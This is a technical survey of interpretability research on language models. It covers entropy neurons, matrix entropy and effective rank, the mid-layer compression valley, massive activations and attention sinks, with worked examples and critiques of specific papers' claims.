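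Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense features reflect something real in the activations. They removed the directions of the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect.

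In the model's last layer, only 0.4% of the features have more than a fifth of their length in W's last ten singular directions. Three quarters of these are dense, and they make up 40% of all dense features in that layer. Sun and colleagues repeated the frozen-normalisation test on one of them. Removing its direction from the activations lowered the output entropy, but much less when the normalisation was frozen. This supports the mechanism without relying on individual neurons, although three of the researchers also worked on the original study.

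Some of the other features in the null space had hardly any effect on the entropy, so these directions probably have other uses. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes one such use in LLaMA2 models. An early MLP writes a vector with a very large norm to the first token, almost entirely within the 5% of directions that W responds to least. The first token then becomes an attention sink, which receives much of the attention without carrying relevant content.

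Cancedda concludes that the main function of these directions is to support attention sinks. This is compatible with their role in entropy neurons, because the vector on the first token disappears in the last few layers and the entropy neurons write in the last layer. But this conclusion also means that a high ρ is not enough to show that a neuron regulates entropy, and that an ablation is needed too.

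Cancedda also found that the direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency. If this holds in other models, token frequency neurons write to directions where W's singular values are largest, while entropy neurons write to directions where they are smallest.

### Larger models and earlier layers

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in five models, the largest being Llama-3-8B. They found candidates in all five, making up at most 0.2% of the last layer's neurons. But the original search criteria don't fully carry over. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write into the null space have shorter output vectors than the others, so they dropped the requirement of large weights. The size of the null space also depends on where one judges the singular values to drop. Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions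 in GPT-2, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12.

They then tested whether the neurons suppress copying, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can output "Italy" from the context, "France" from its training, or something else. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the source of the output changed when they set the neurons to their average value, or to three standard deviations below or above it. If the most extreme value observed was closer to the average than three standard deviations, they used that value instead.

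| Model | Average | Far below average | Far above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.9% | 99.5% |

Setting the neurons to their average value causes small changes, although they are larger than those from at least 90% of random sets of neurons. The evidence about copying is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the neurons switched 6.2% of the answers that had come from neither the context nor training to the answer in the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Only 0.5% of the answers that had come from training switched to the answer in the context, fewer than with random neurons.

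This experiment also probably does not measure the entropy mechanism. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked token, and shrinking all logits by the same factor can't change which token that is. Llama's final normalisation adds no constant that could change the ranking. The changed answers in Llama-3-8B must therefore come mainly from the part of the neurons' output that directly changes the logits through W. At extreme values, this part is evidently large enough to change almost every answer.

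Neurons in the last layer are probably not the only components that adjust confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, accuracy levelled off around layer 26 of 32. The calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, so confidence was still changing after the answers had mostly settled. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy, which they consider weak evidence that several layers contribute to calibration.

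The temporary overconfidence may partly come from the logit lens, which leaves out what later layers add. If those layers write into the null space, an early readout will have larger logits than the final prediction. The peak would still be evidence that several late layers adjust the entropy, but the model itself would never have been overconfident.

### What makes the neurons fire

The best clues about what activates entropy neurons come from repeated text. Models copy with the help of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues switched off the strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Switching off the strongest one lowered neuron 2378's average value during the second copy of the text from about 9 to about 4, and switching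 off the top three brought it close to its level during the first copy. Switching off other heads made little difference.

Stolfo and colleagues then replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy. This removes information about which token to copy but keeps what the outputs share during repetition. The neuron's value fell only to about 8, so the neuron seems to depend mostly on a general signal that the text is repeating.

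But when they added the average output during the first copy, the neurons hardly responded. The heads' direct contribution to most of the entropy neurons is often negative, even though the heads ultimately make them fire. Later components must therefore convert the signal. The main candidates are an attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that these components also detect repeated tokens and respond only when both signals are present, but they did not test this. Their hypothesis also doesn't explain what makes neuron 2378 fire when the model is about to make a confident mistake in text that doesn't repeat.

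## Matrix entropy and effective rank: how evenly activations spread over directions

The singular values of a set of activations change with the text and the layer, unlike those of the unembedding matrix. Several measures condense the activations' singular values into a single number, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the weaker directions.

### From dot products to matrix entropy

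Suppose a cloud consists of the two points (2, 1) and (1, 2). If we write them as the rows of a matrix Z, the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of points. Each point's dot product with itself is 5, and the dot product of the two points is 4, so the rows of K are (5, 4) and (4, 5).

The eigenvalues of K are the squared singular values of Z, in this case 9 and 1. They sum to the trace of K (the sum of its diagonal entries, here 10), which is the total squared length of the points. Dividing each eigenvalue by the trace gives each direction's share p of that total, 0.9 and 0.1. The matrix entropy of order α is then

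S_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

for any positive α except 1. The power α controls how much the small shares matter. At α = 2, the shares 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so the weaker direction contributes very little. As α approaches 0, every non-zero share approaches 1 and all directions count equally. An appendix by Skean and colleagues has this the wrong way round, stating that small eigenvalues contribute more at larger α. The division by 1 − α puts the different orders on the same scale: if n directions have equal shares, S_α is log n for every α.

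At α = 1 the formula is 0/0, because the shares sum to one and log 1 is zero. The limit is the ratio of the two derivatives. The derivative of the numerator at α = 1 is Σ p log p, and that of the denominator is −1, so

S₁ = −Σ p log p

This is the matrix entropy of the earlier sections. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33 nats, or 0.47 bits.

Order 2 is easier to compute, because Σ p² equals the sum of the squared entries of K divided by the squared trace. In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) prove this identity and use it to avoid calculating eigenvalues. In the example, (25 + 16 + 16 + 25) / 100 = 0.82, which matches 0.81 + 0.01.

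### Counting directions

Taking the exponential of a matrix entropy turns it into a count of directions. The exponential of S₁ is an effective rank, and the exponential of S₂, which equals 1 / Σ p², is the participation ratio. Anisotropy is often measured as the largest share p.

| Measure | Definition | Value for (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero singular values | 2 |
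| Effective rank, unsquared | exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to one | 1.75 |
| Effective rank, squared | exponential of S₁ | 1.38 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p² | 1.22 |
| Anisotropy | largest share p | 0.90 |
| Mean cosine similarity | average over pairs of the dot product divided by both lengths | 0.80 |

Mean cosine similarity is also called anisotropy, but the spectrum doesn't determine it. The points (3, 0) and (0, 1) have singular values 3 and 1, the same as the two points in the table, but their cosine similarity is 0. If a large cloud lies on a line through the origin, with half of its points on each side of the origin, its largest share is 1 and its mean cosine similarity is about 0. Mean cosine similarity is high when the activations are offset from the origin in a common direction, whereas the largest share is high when they lie near one line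 through the origin, even if they fall on both sides of the origin.

Squared cosines are more closely related to the spectrum. If all activations have length 1, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each activation paired with itself.

### Squared or unsquared singular values

People often confuse the two effective ranks in the table. Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007 and defined it using the singular values themselves. The other version squares the singular values first, which widens the gaps between strong and weak directions, so it is never larger than Roy and Vetterli's.

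The difference is modest for singular values of 3 and 1, but it can be much larger when one direction dominates, as it does in many language models. Suppose a cloud of activations has one singular value of 100 and a hundred singular values of 1. Its effective rank is 20 without squaring and 1.11 with it. A second cloud with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2 either way, so squaring reverses which cloud has the higher effective rank.

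Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that effective rank is at most the exponential of S₁, and conclude that a large effective rank implies a high matrix entropy. But under Roy and Vetterli's definition, which they cite, effective rank is at least the exponential of S₁. In the example, effective rank is 1.75 and the exponential of S₁ is 1.38. If effective rank is computed from squared singular values instead, the two quantities are equal and the theorem is trivial. The error in the proof is that it scales the singular values and the eigenvalues separately, so that each list sums to one, but still assumes that each eigenvalue is the square of its singular value. In the example the scaled lists are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.1), and 0.75 squared is 0.56, not 0.9. Their experiments don't depend on the theorem, but anyone who uses it to convert between published figures will get the direction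 of the inequality wrong.

The confusion can also affect how researchers interpret a result. Du, Dong and Ning (*Latent Thinking Optimization*, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same block 32 times before it produces an answer. On maths and programming problems, they compared the activations after each pass for right and wrong answers. The activations for right answers consistently had higher entropy, which they interpreted as richer information, and lower effective rank, which they interpreted as less noise.

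If matrix entropy and effective rank were computed from the same spectrum under the same convention, effective rank would be the exponential of the entropy, and the two would rise and fall together. They don't here, so the calculations must differ, perhaps in whether they square the singular values or centre the activations. If the difference is squaring, activations for right answers spread more evenly over the strong directions and less over the weak ones. That pattern may well be real, but we can't tell from it which directions carry information and which carry noise.

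### What the spectrum leaves out

K has the same non-zero eigenvalues as ZᵀZ. Each entry of ZᵀZ is the product of two coordinates, or of one coordinate with itself, summed over all points. Matrix entropy depends only on these second moments, so two clouds of points that share them have the same matrix entropy, even if their shapes differ.

For example, suppose one layer places 1,000 activations at the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 250 at each, and another spreads 1,000 distinct activations evenly over a disc of radius 2 around the origin. In both layers, the squares of each coordinate sum to about 1,000 and the products of the two coordinates sum to about zero, so the matrix entropy is about 1 bit. But the first layer's activations only show which of four groups an input belongs to, while the second layer's identify each input. The Shannon entropy of the activation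 as a random variable is therefore 2 bits in the first layer and about 10 bits in the second.

This matters for a bound on mutual information in Skean and colleagues' framework. The bound starts from InfoNCE, a loss that is low when altered copies of the same prompt are easy to match with each other among N prompts. Subtracting the loss from log N gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the prompt X and the activation Z. The upper bound is the Shannon entropy of Z:

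log N − InfoNCE ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z)

The steps so far are standard, but the framework then substitutes dataset entropy for H(Z), and neither the first nor the final version of the paper proves that this is valid. If each of the 1,000 points on the disc comes from a different, equally likely prompt, the mutual information is about 10 bits, while the dataset entropy is 1 bit. More generally, the matrix entropy of activations with 1,024 entries can't exceed 10 bits, no matter how many prompts produce distinct activations.

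Another of their theorems states that dataset entropy is higher when prompt entropy is at its maximum than when it is at its minimum. The proof assumes random inputs instead of text and omits the division by the trace. In each case, the prompts' averaged activations have equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. Dividing by the trace therefore makes the dataset entropy of N prompts about log N in both cases, which removes the difference.

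Skean and colleagues present matrix entropy as a common framework for seven measures of a layer's activations. Three are prompt entropy, dataset entropy and effective rank. Another three, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, measure how stable activations are when the prompt contains typos. The seventh is curvature, the average angle by which the path through a prompt's activations turns from one token to the next.

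This unification doesn't fully extend to curvature, which we can calculate from the dot products in K but not from the matrix entropy. Reordering the tokens can change the curvature without changing the eigenvalues, which determine the entropy. For example, a path through the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line never turns, so its average angle is 0 degrees. If the tokens come in the order 0, 2, 1, 3, the path reverses direction twice and the average angle rises to 180 degrees.

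### Middle layers and embedding tasks

The paper's experiments are more convincing than its theorems. Skean and colleagues used each layer's activations as embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) in 32 tasks, such as classifying reviews, grouping articles by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. They compared decoder models such as Pythia and Llama 3 with BERT, in which every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token.

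In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The improvement was between 2% and 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle of the network. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores always gives some advantage, but that wouldn't by itself put the best layer near the middle so consistently. A plausible reason is that the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token, while an embedding task needs other information.

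Skean and colleagues connect the advantage of intermediate layers over the last layer to a balance between compressing information and preserving it. In Pythia, prompt entropy dips deeply in the middle layers, especially in larger models. Mamba and BERT also have intermediate layers that outperform the last, but prompt entropy is flatter across Mamba's layers and stays generally high in BERT, so a deep dip is evidently not necessary for good middle layers.

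A dip in entropy is also not sufficient for the middle layers to perform best. Skean and colleagues also tested image models. AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, has a dip in entropy and its best accuracy in the middle layers. Its successor AIMv2 also has the dip, but its middle layers are not better than its last. BEiT, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, has a large dip in dataset entropy, but its accuracy rises through the last layer.

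Fine-tuning gives another reason for doubt. Skean and colleagues measured two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce better embeddings. Compared with the original, one had higher prompt entropy and the other had lower, but both were more stable under small changes to the text.

They also compared Qwen 2.5 with a version trained on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. The latter had higher prompt entropy, which they take as a sign that it retains more context. They treat this retention as useful, but they also treat low entropy in Pythia's middle layers as useful compression. Either interpretation could be right, but we can't tell which is from entropy alone.

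### Correlations across the layers of one model

Skean and colleagues tested whether the measures track quality by comparing them with average task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M. They mainly report distance correlation, which is 0 for independent quantities and near 1 for strongly dependent ones. Its value was 0.81 for both prompt entropy and dataset entropy, and 0.86 for DiME, the highest of the six measures.

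Distance correlation has no sign, but the appendix also reports signed correlations. These are negative for both entropies, at −0.77 by one method and around −0.4 by another. Layers with lower entropy tended to do better, even though the paper's theory links higher entropy to more robust representations.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia 410M has only 24 layers, and neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the layers are far from independent observations. Performance also peaks near the middle of the network. Any quantity that peaks or dips at a similar depth will correlate with it, even one unrelated to activations, such as a layer's distance from the middle. A better test would compare different models at the same relative depth, or check whether entropy still predicts performance after controlling for depth.

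*Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same question, has the same problem. It reports a correlation of −0.43 between prompt entropy and MMLU performance across the layers of Llama3-8B, from the second layer onward. The paper calls this strongly negative, but a linear relation of that strength leaves about four fifths of the variance unexplained.

A harder test of the measures is to use them to choose a layer without seeing the task scores. Skean and colleagues tried this with Pythia-410M and with LLM2Vec-8B, a model adapted for embeddings. For each task, they chose the layer where a given measure was lowest. The table gives the average score over the 32 tasks, in percent.

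| Choice of layer | Pythia-410M | LLM2Vec-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, chosen using the scores | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Last layer | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| Lowest DiME | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Lowest InfoNCE | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| Lowest dataset entropy | 48.1 | 50.4 |

In Pythia, choosing the layer by dataset entropy recovers less than half of the possible improvement. In LLM2Vec-8B, the same rule scores 13.5 points lower than using the last layer. The rule relies on a negative correlation found in Pythia, which evidently doesn't hold in LLM2Vec-8B.

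In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Skean and colleagues recommend measuring prompt entropy to find the best layers, and testing layers between 20% and 70% of the way through the network. Testing layers is sound advice because it measures performance on the actual task. There is less evidence for using prompt entropy, because the published comparison of selection rules doesn't include it.

### Repetition, randomness and length

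Skean and colleagues also tested how unusual prompts affect prompt entropy in Pythia 410M. They replaced increasingly many tokens in Wikipedia passages with another token from the same passage, until one example read only "Mint Mint Mint". Prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. They conclude that the model detects the repetition and discards redundant information.

Some of this fall in entropy would occur even if the model did not recognize the repetition. Suppose a prompt has four different tokens, with input vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Its matrix entropy is 2 bits. If copies of the first token replace the second and third, the two remaining directions have shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.81 bits before any layer has processed the text. A fall in the middle layers therefore shows that the model compresses repetition only if it is larger than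 the fall at the input.

The same caution applies to the opposite test, which replaced tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary. Entropy rose, mostly in the early layers, while deeper layers changed less. Early activations are still close to the input vectors, and random tokens are more varied than those of ordinary text. The smaller change in deeper layers shows that matrix entropy there depends less on which tokens the prompt contains. This may not be a sign of robustness, because in models where the first token's activation has a much larger norm than the rest, that activation can dominate the spectrum whatever the other tokens are.

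In a third test, raw entropy rose as prompts lengthened from 64 to 1,024 tokens. In the first version of the paper, Skean and colleagues also report that normalised entropy grows more slowly, and suggest that each additional token contributes less unique information. Part of the slowdown is again arithmetic, because N points have an entropy of at most log N, so doubling the number of tokens raises the maximum by only one bit.

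### Choosing layers for a draft model

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses matrix entropy to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once. In the EAGLE3 method, the draft model also receives activations from three of the large model's layers, by default one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

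Goel and colleagues look for the three layers whose activations, joined into one long vector per token, have the highest matrix entropy. Skean and colleagues did the opposite for embeddings, choosing the layer with the lowest entropy. The two rules don't contradict each other, because they apply to different tasks and different clouds of activations, but they show that neither high nor low matrix entropy is a general sign of a useful layer.

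In Qwen3-4B, the chosen layers increased the average number of accepted tokens by 1.6 to 2.2% over the default. A single layer with high entropy did as well as the three default layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method did 1.0% worse than the default on average, even though the chosen set had much higher matrix entropy (0.910 vs. 0.687). Goel and colleagues attribute this to Llama's layers being similar to one another, which would make the choice of layers matter less.

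As a control, they trained a draft model on the three layers of Qwen3-4B with the lowest joint entropy, and it did worse than the default. But these were the first two layers and the last one. The input vectors have gone through little processing by the first two layers, so their depth could explain the result as well as their entropy. Goel and colleagues also had to add depth to their own rule because Llama's first layer has high matrix entropy. When they choose a single layer, they require it to be in the second half of the network.

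Before comparing layers, Goel and colleagues use output entropy to select the 30% of tokens where the model is least certain what comes next. This reduces the variation in matrix entropy between prompts by 36 to 48%, depending on the depth. They then rank the layers by matrix entropy, which they couldn't do with the output entropy of the last layer. Matrix entropy does add something here, but the gains are small and appear in only one of the two models.

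### Detecting wrong answers

Medina and colleagues combine the two entropies to detect wrong answers. They suggest that when a model recalls a fact, its activations stay close to a few directions, and that when it makes something up, they wander through many. Their score for an answer is

(1 + S) · R

where R is the uncertainty of the least certain tokens, based on output entropy and the size of the logits. S is the order-2 matrix entropy of the generated tokens' activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over all layers. The geometry can therefore at most double the token uncertainty.

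Medina and colleagues tested the score on three models and six sets of questions. Its average AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 67.6, compared with 65.5 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. They emphasise that their score was the best in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but for that count they compared it with only two other methods. If we add the average log probability and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, the score is best or tied for best in nine combinations.

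It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the geometry. Medina and colleagues tested many variants, but none that keeps R and removes S. The closest comparison is with LogTokU, an existing token-based method with an average AUC of 57.4. When they multiplied the same kind of token uncertainty by 1 + S, the average was still 57.4. This suggests that their score beats LogTokU mainly because it measures token uncertainty differently.

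They also argue that multiplying the two entropies is essential, because adding them reduced the average AUC to 62.1. However, they define R as a negative number that decreases as uncertainty grows. Multiplying R by a larger 1 + S makes an answer count as less certain, but adding a larger S to R makes it count as more certain. The additive version may have done poorly only because S had the wrong sign.

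The best evidence that matrix entropy adds information beyond output entropy comes from Qwen 2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Among answers with below-average token uncertainty, matrix entropy still separated many of the wrong answers from the right ones. If this result holds up, matrix entropy would help detect confident mistakes, which output entropy is bound to miss.

But answer length could produce the same pattern. Matrix entropy depends on the number of tokens, and dividing by the logarithm of that number doesn't necessarily remove the dependence. If wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than right ones, S would differ between them even if the model's activations never wandered. Comparing right and wrong answers with the same length and output entropy would separate the two explanations.

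## The drop in matrix entropy in the middle layers, and the large activations behind it

In many language models, the matrix entropy of a prompt's activations falls steeply in the early layers, stays low through the middle layers and rises again towards the end. Researchers call this the compression valley. In Llama 3 8B, for example, normalised matrix entropy (the entropy divided by its largest possible value) drops to 0.02. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that would be an effective rank of about 1.1, which means all 100 activations would lie close to a single line.

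### An information bottleneck

Skean and colleagues proposed the first explanation, that the valley is an information bottleneck, a stage where a network discards details of its input and keeps what its task requires. They attribute it to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In their view, this objective leads a model like Pythia to filter out non-local details in its middle layers, while BERT has access to the whole text at once and has less need to discard anything.

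Some of their results fit this explanation. During the training of Pythia 410M, entropy in the middle layers fell steadily, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. The image model AIM is also autoregressive, and its entropy drops in the middle layers, where its accuracy is best.

Mamba also learns by predicting the next token but has no large drop in matrix entropy in its middle layers, so autoregressive training can't be enough to cause one.

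Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. It fell markedly only where a block's output is added to the residual stream. The block outputs themselves and the activations going into attention often showed only mild compression. Skean and colleagues suggest that adding outputs to the stream filters out noise. A simpler explanation is that the drop comes from differences in length between activations, because the activations going into attention have just been normalised to roughly the same length.

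### How one long activation lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single activation forces matrix entropy down if it is long enough, whatever directions the other activations point in. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others.

The top squared singular value, σ₁², is the largest sum of squared projections that any line through the origin can achieve. The sum for one particular line is therefore a lower bound on σ₁², and we can choose the line through the first token's activation. The first token lies on this line and contributes M. Another token contributes its squared length times cos² θ, where θ is its angle to the line. If αR is the total of these other contributions, then

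σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The alignment term α is 0 if all the other tokens are at right angles to the first, and 1 if they all lie on its line. Since the total squared length is M + R, the top direction's share of it, p₁, is at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

The bound on entropy follows from splitting the entropy into two parts. The split between the top direction and everything else contributes −p₁ log p₁ − (1 − p₁) log(1 − p₁). The remaining share, 1 − p₁, can spread over at most r − 1 other directions, where r is the rank, so it contributes at most (1 − p₁) log(r − 1). The sum of the two parts falls as p₁ rises above 1/r. If p is at least 1/r, we can therefore replace p₁ with the smaller p:

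H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

All three terms go to zero as p approaches 1.

Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens whose activations all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The effective rank is 101. If the first activation grows to length 100 and the other 100 stay the same, then M is 10,000, R is 100, α is 0 and p is 0.990. The bound is 0.101 nats, and it is exact here because the remaining share is spread evenly. The effective rank therefore falls to 1.11. Rescaling every activation to the same length, as normalisation roughly does before each block, returns the effective rank to 101.

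R also grows with the number of tokens. With 1,000 ordinary tokens instead of 100, the same long activation would give an effective rank of 2.5. A valley can therefore look shallower on longer prompts even if the model processes every token in the same way.

### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the length of the first token's activation vector with matrix entropy in six models, using 7,500 maths word problems. Entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's activation grew by a factor of a thousand or more. Changes in the two quantities from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. This correlation probably depends mostly on one or two abrupt jumps per model, so it is stronger evidence that the jumps coincide than that the two quantities are closely related at other layers.

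The jump occurred at the same layer for every input (layer 5 in Pythia 410M, for example), and the curves were similar for code and ordinary prose. The long activation and the valley both appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia's training.

The theorem also predicts how far the entropy drops. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the theorem's upper bound. Leaving out the alignment term made little difference, so the drop there comes from the length of the first token's activation vector, not from the other tokens' vectors lining up with it.

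The Llama 3 8B ablation described in the first section confirms that the long activation causes the drop in entropy. Without the first MLP's contribution to the first token, normalised entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that would be an effective rank of 6 to 10 instead of 1.1. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long activation builds up in several stages. Removing one stage made the drop smaller, and removing all of them eliminated it.

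Entropy drops in Gemma 7B's middle layers for a slightly different reason. All of its activations start out long, and the early layers shorten every activation except the first token's. The shortened activations grow again towards the final layers. The bound depends on lengths only through the ratio of M to R, so shrinking R has the same effect as increasing M.

Some models have several massive activations. With n of them, up to n directions can dominate the spectrum, but there may be fewer if some point the same way. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that, from layer 2 onwards, the later tokens with massive activations point in nearly the same direction as the first token.

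Another reason to doubt that the valley reflects compression of the prompt is that the first token receives no information from the rest of the prompt, since each token in an autoregressive transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, that marker's activation at a given layer is identical across prompts.

Qwen3-4B has no start marker, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's activation still points in almost the same direction for very different inputs. The direction that dominates the spectrum in these middle layers therefore contains almost no information about the text.

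### Whether the other tokens are compressed

The middle layers might still compress the other tokens. This would barely change matrix entropy when the first token accounts for nearly all the squared length, so a test has to leave out the long activations or rescale every activation to the same length.

Wang's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B, described in the first section, come close to such a test. When every activation was rescaled to the same length, the middle layer used more directions than the last layer.

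Keys and values, the vectors that attention computes from each normalised activation, show a similar pattern. *KV-CoRE* (2026) found that their effective rank in Qwen3-4B, measured on five datasets, was often higher in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Each layer has its own matrices for computing keys and values, so this is only indirect evidence about the activations. But if normalised activations in the middle layers lay close to a single line, their keys and values would too.

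Models may differ here. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, leaving out the first token eliminated the dominant direction in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. The direction that remained in Qwen could come from other tokens with large norms, or from real compression, and leaving out one position isn't enough to tell which.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the attention and MLP blocks separately in the layer with the strongest compression. Attention raised the effective rank by about 5% on average, and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. Both effects had the same direction in both models and on all three datasets. However, if the cloud includes a dominant first token, changes this small can come from a change in that token's length relative to the others, in which case they are little evidence of how the blocks treat ordinary tokens.

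Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, thoroughly checked a different measure, which summarises how quickly activations change from layer to layer. They repeated their analysis without the first token, with every token rescaled to the same length, and without the first principal direction. Fifteen of their sixteen models fell below a reference value in the original analysis, and all sixteen did under the controls. A similar check of the compression valley would recompute prompt entropy at every layer in the models where Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the valley.

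### Outlier coordinates

Earlier work on cosine similarity identified a related problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates of GPT-2's activations have extremely large values and can dominate the similarity between any two tokens. For example, the activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate their similarity is 0.

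In a matrix with one row per token, a long activation is a large row and an outlier coordinate is a large column. Swapping rows and columns doesn't change the singular values, so the theorem applies to columns as well. One large column, like one large row, forces matrix entropy down no matter how varied the rest of the matrix is.

The two problems need different corrections. Suppose the 101 activations of length 1 from the earlier example each gain an extra coordinate with the value 100. The effective rank falls from 101 to just above 1. Rescaling doesn't help, since all the activations already have the same length. Centring removes the shared coordinate and raises the effective rank to 100. When the problem is one long activation, rescaling helps but centring doesn't, because that activation is still far from all the others afterwards.

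Real massive activations have both problems, since most of their length lies in a few coordinates. A measurement that corrects only one may still mainly reflect the other.

### Attention sinks

The drop in entropy often occurs in the same layers as attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when the head has no useful information to move. In many models, such a head puts its weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

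Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count an attention head as a sink if tokens in that head give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, 85 to 100% of heads were sinks. Removing the long activation reduced that share to zero.

The direction of the first token's activation probably explains this result. After normalisation, a massive activation becomes nearly the same vector at every layer, which gives attention heads a fixed target. Its length alone can't attract attention, because normalisation removes it before the attention block. The theorem doesn't explain the result either, because it concerns only the spectrum.

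The evidence linking long activations to sinks is weaker than the evidence linking them to the valley. Changes in the length of the first token's activation correlated at only 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks one layer later. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found models in which the sinks remained after an ablation removed the valley.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or sinks without suppressing the other or making the model worse. Whether sinks form depends on the number of dimensions in each head and on the lengths of the training texts. The paper concludes that massive activations and sinks usually occur together because of how standard transformers use normalisation, rather than because one requires the other.

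Other changes reduce both the large activations and the attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares Pythia-410M with a version that has a learned gate on the attention output. The gate reduced the largest activation value from 17,536 to 378 and also weakened the sinks. This is compatible with the previous result, since an intervention that affects both doesn't show that either one needs the other.

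Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations have a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate channel reserved for producing the output. Massive activations reappeared inside that channel. The paper takes this as evidence that they have a function, because the channel might have eliminated them if they were a side effect of using one stream for everything.

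Shi and colleagues tested this more directly by masking the first token's input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, from the layer where the massive activation appears. Masking all of the input reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 37.9%, but fine-tuning the model with the mask in place brought it to 62.2%. The trained model therefore relies heavily on this token but can learn to do nearly as well without it, at least on these benchmarks. Masking 10% of the input's coordinates raised accuracy slightly, to 64.9%.

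These experiments examine how useful the first token is. None shows that low matrix entropy is useful, because a head receives normalised activations, not the spectrum of the whole set of activations.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the valley and the sinks together to describe how models organise their computation. They divide the network into three phases.

| Phase | Depth | Attention | Activation lengths | Matrix entropy |
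|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | broad | mostly similar | high |
| Compress | 20–85% | mainly on the first token | first token far longer | low |
| Refine | 85–100% | sharp, often on the current or previous token | more similar again | rising |

They use the mixing score, their average of attention entropy, to identify the first phase. The score starts above 0.7 and drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers.

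A low score doesn't necessarily mean that tokens have stopped exchanging information. A head that attends only to the previous token has an attention entropy of zero, the same as a perfect sink, but it may copy a lot of information from that token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge this and use separate measures to identify sinks.

Sinks also vary with the text, unlike the large activation that causes the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts with strong and weak sinks from a set of 20,000. Attention to the first token differed mainly in the middle and late layers, while early mixing was nearly the same. If all the prompts begin with the same marker, the marker's activation can't explain these differences, so they must come from how later tokens attend to it.

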